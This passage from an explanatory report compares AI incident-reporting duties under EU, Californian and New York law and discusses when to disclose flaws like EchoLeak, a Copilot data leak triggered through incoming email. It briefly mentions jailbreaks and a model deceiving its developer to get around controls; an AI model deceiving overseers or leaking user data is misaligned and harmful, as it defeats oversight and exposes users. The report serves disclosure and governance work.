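| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
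| EU Code of Practice for such models | Providers that have signed it | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
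| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours |

Only the Cyber Resilience Act requires reporting of a vulnerability itself, and only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. EchoLeak would not have triggered any of these duties, because nobody knew of an attack. A laboratory that confirms a dangerous jailbreak in its own tests may likewise not have to report it to the authorities.

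Manufacturers send reports under the Cyber Resilience Act to a national incident response team and to ENISA. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. It may not apply if the insurer's customers use the claims assistant through a web page, but if they use an app sold in the EU, the company that sells the app may have 24 hours to report the garage's attack after learning of it.

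The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A leak of bank details might count as the last of these. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and an assistant that answers questions about car repairs probably isn't one. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) also reports that the high-risk rules have moved to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will probably have little effect before then, but the duty on providers of the largest models already applies.

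California defines an incident more narrowly than the EU Code does. Theft of a model's weights counts in California only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while under the EU Code it could require a report within five days. California does not require injury when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's deadline will be much shorter than California's. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Mondaq (2026).

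The insurer is more likely to owe a report under data protection law than under any of these laws, which were written mainly for others. In the EU, an organisation responsible for personal data generally must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours, and a supplier that handles the data must tell that organisation without undue delay. If nobody has exploited the flaw, the insurer usually depends on its contract with the supplier to be told about it. Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations include model vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies and tell users about a model's inherent limitations, but neither recommendation obliges a supplier to warn its customers.

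### When to publish a flaw that affects many models

Aim waited until Microsoft had completely fixed EchoLeak before it published anything. This protected Copilot's users from attackers who would have copied the method. But Gruss thought other companies' agents might have the same weakness, and hoped that publication would make those companies "wake up". They had no fix ready when Aim published on 11 June unless they had found the problem themselves.

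The case for delaying disclosure is stronger when a flaw affects many models, because the first company to fix it may expose the others by announcing the fix. A researcher who has to notify each company separately, as Longpre and colleagues describe, needs time to do so and has to hold back publication until every important company has acted. Some copies of a model whose weights anyone can download will never get the fix.

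Secrecy leaves acquirers using a product without knowing the risk. If Aim had followed CERT/CC's default of disclosing a flaw after 45 days, the period would have ended between mid-February and mid-March, before Microsoft first attempted a fix. Even a 90-day period would have ended by 1 May. For over four months, companies using Copilot could not take the flaw into account when deciding whether to keep it away from their most sensitive files. By the time they heard of EchoLeak, a company that kept logs for 30 days could search back only to 12 May.

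Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, which weakens the case for an early warning. Customers could still have switched Copilot off for some staff. But even a vague warning helps attackers. Aim took three months to find the flaw without knowing where to look, and a notice that Copilot could leak data through incoming email would have shortened an attacker's search.

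Waiting also becomes riskier as more companies know about the flaw. If twelve developers receive a report and each has a 5% chance of leaking the details before the fix, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. Someone else may also find the flaw, as the duplicate reports to open-source projects show.

A reasonable compromise is to give all affected developers the full report at once, with a fixed publication date, and to warn acquirers before then if they can do something useful. The warning could name the product and the feature to restrict but leave out the method. If attacks begin, the warning should go out immediately, even without a fix. Developers should keep their logs from the day they receive the report, so that customers who hear about the flaw months later can still find out whether anyone used it against them.
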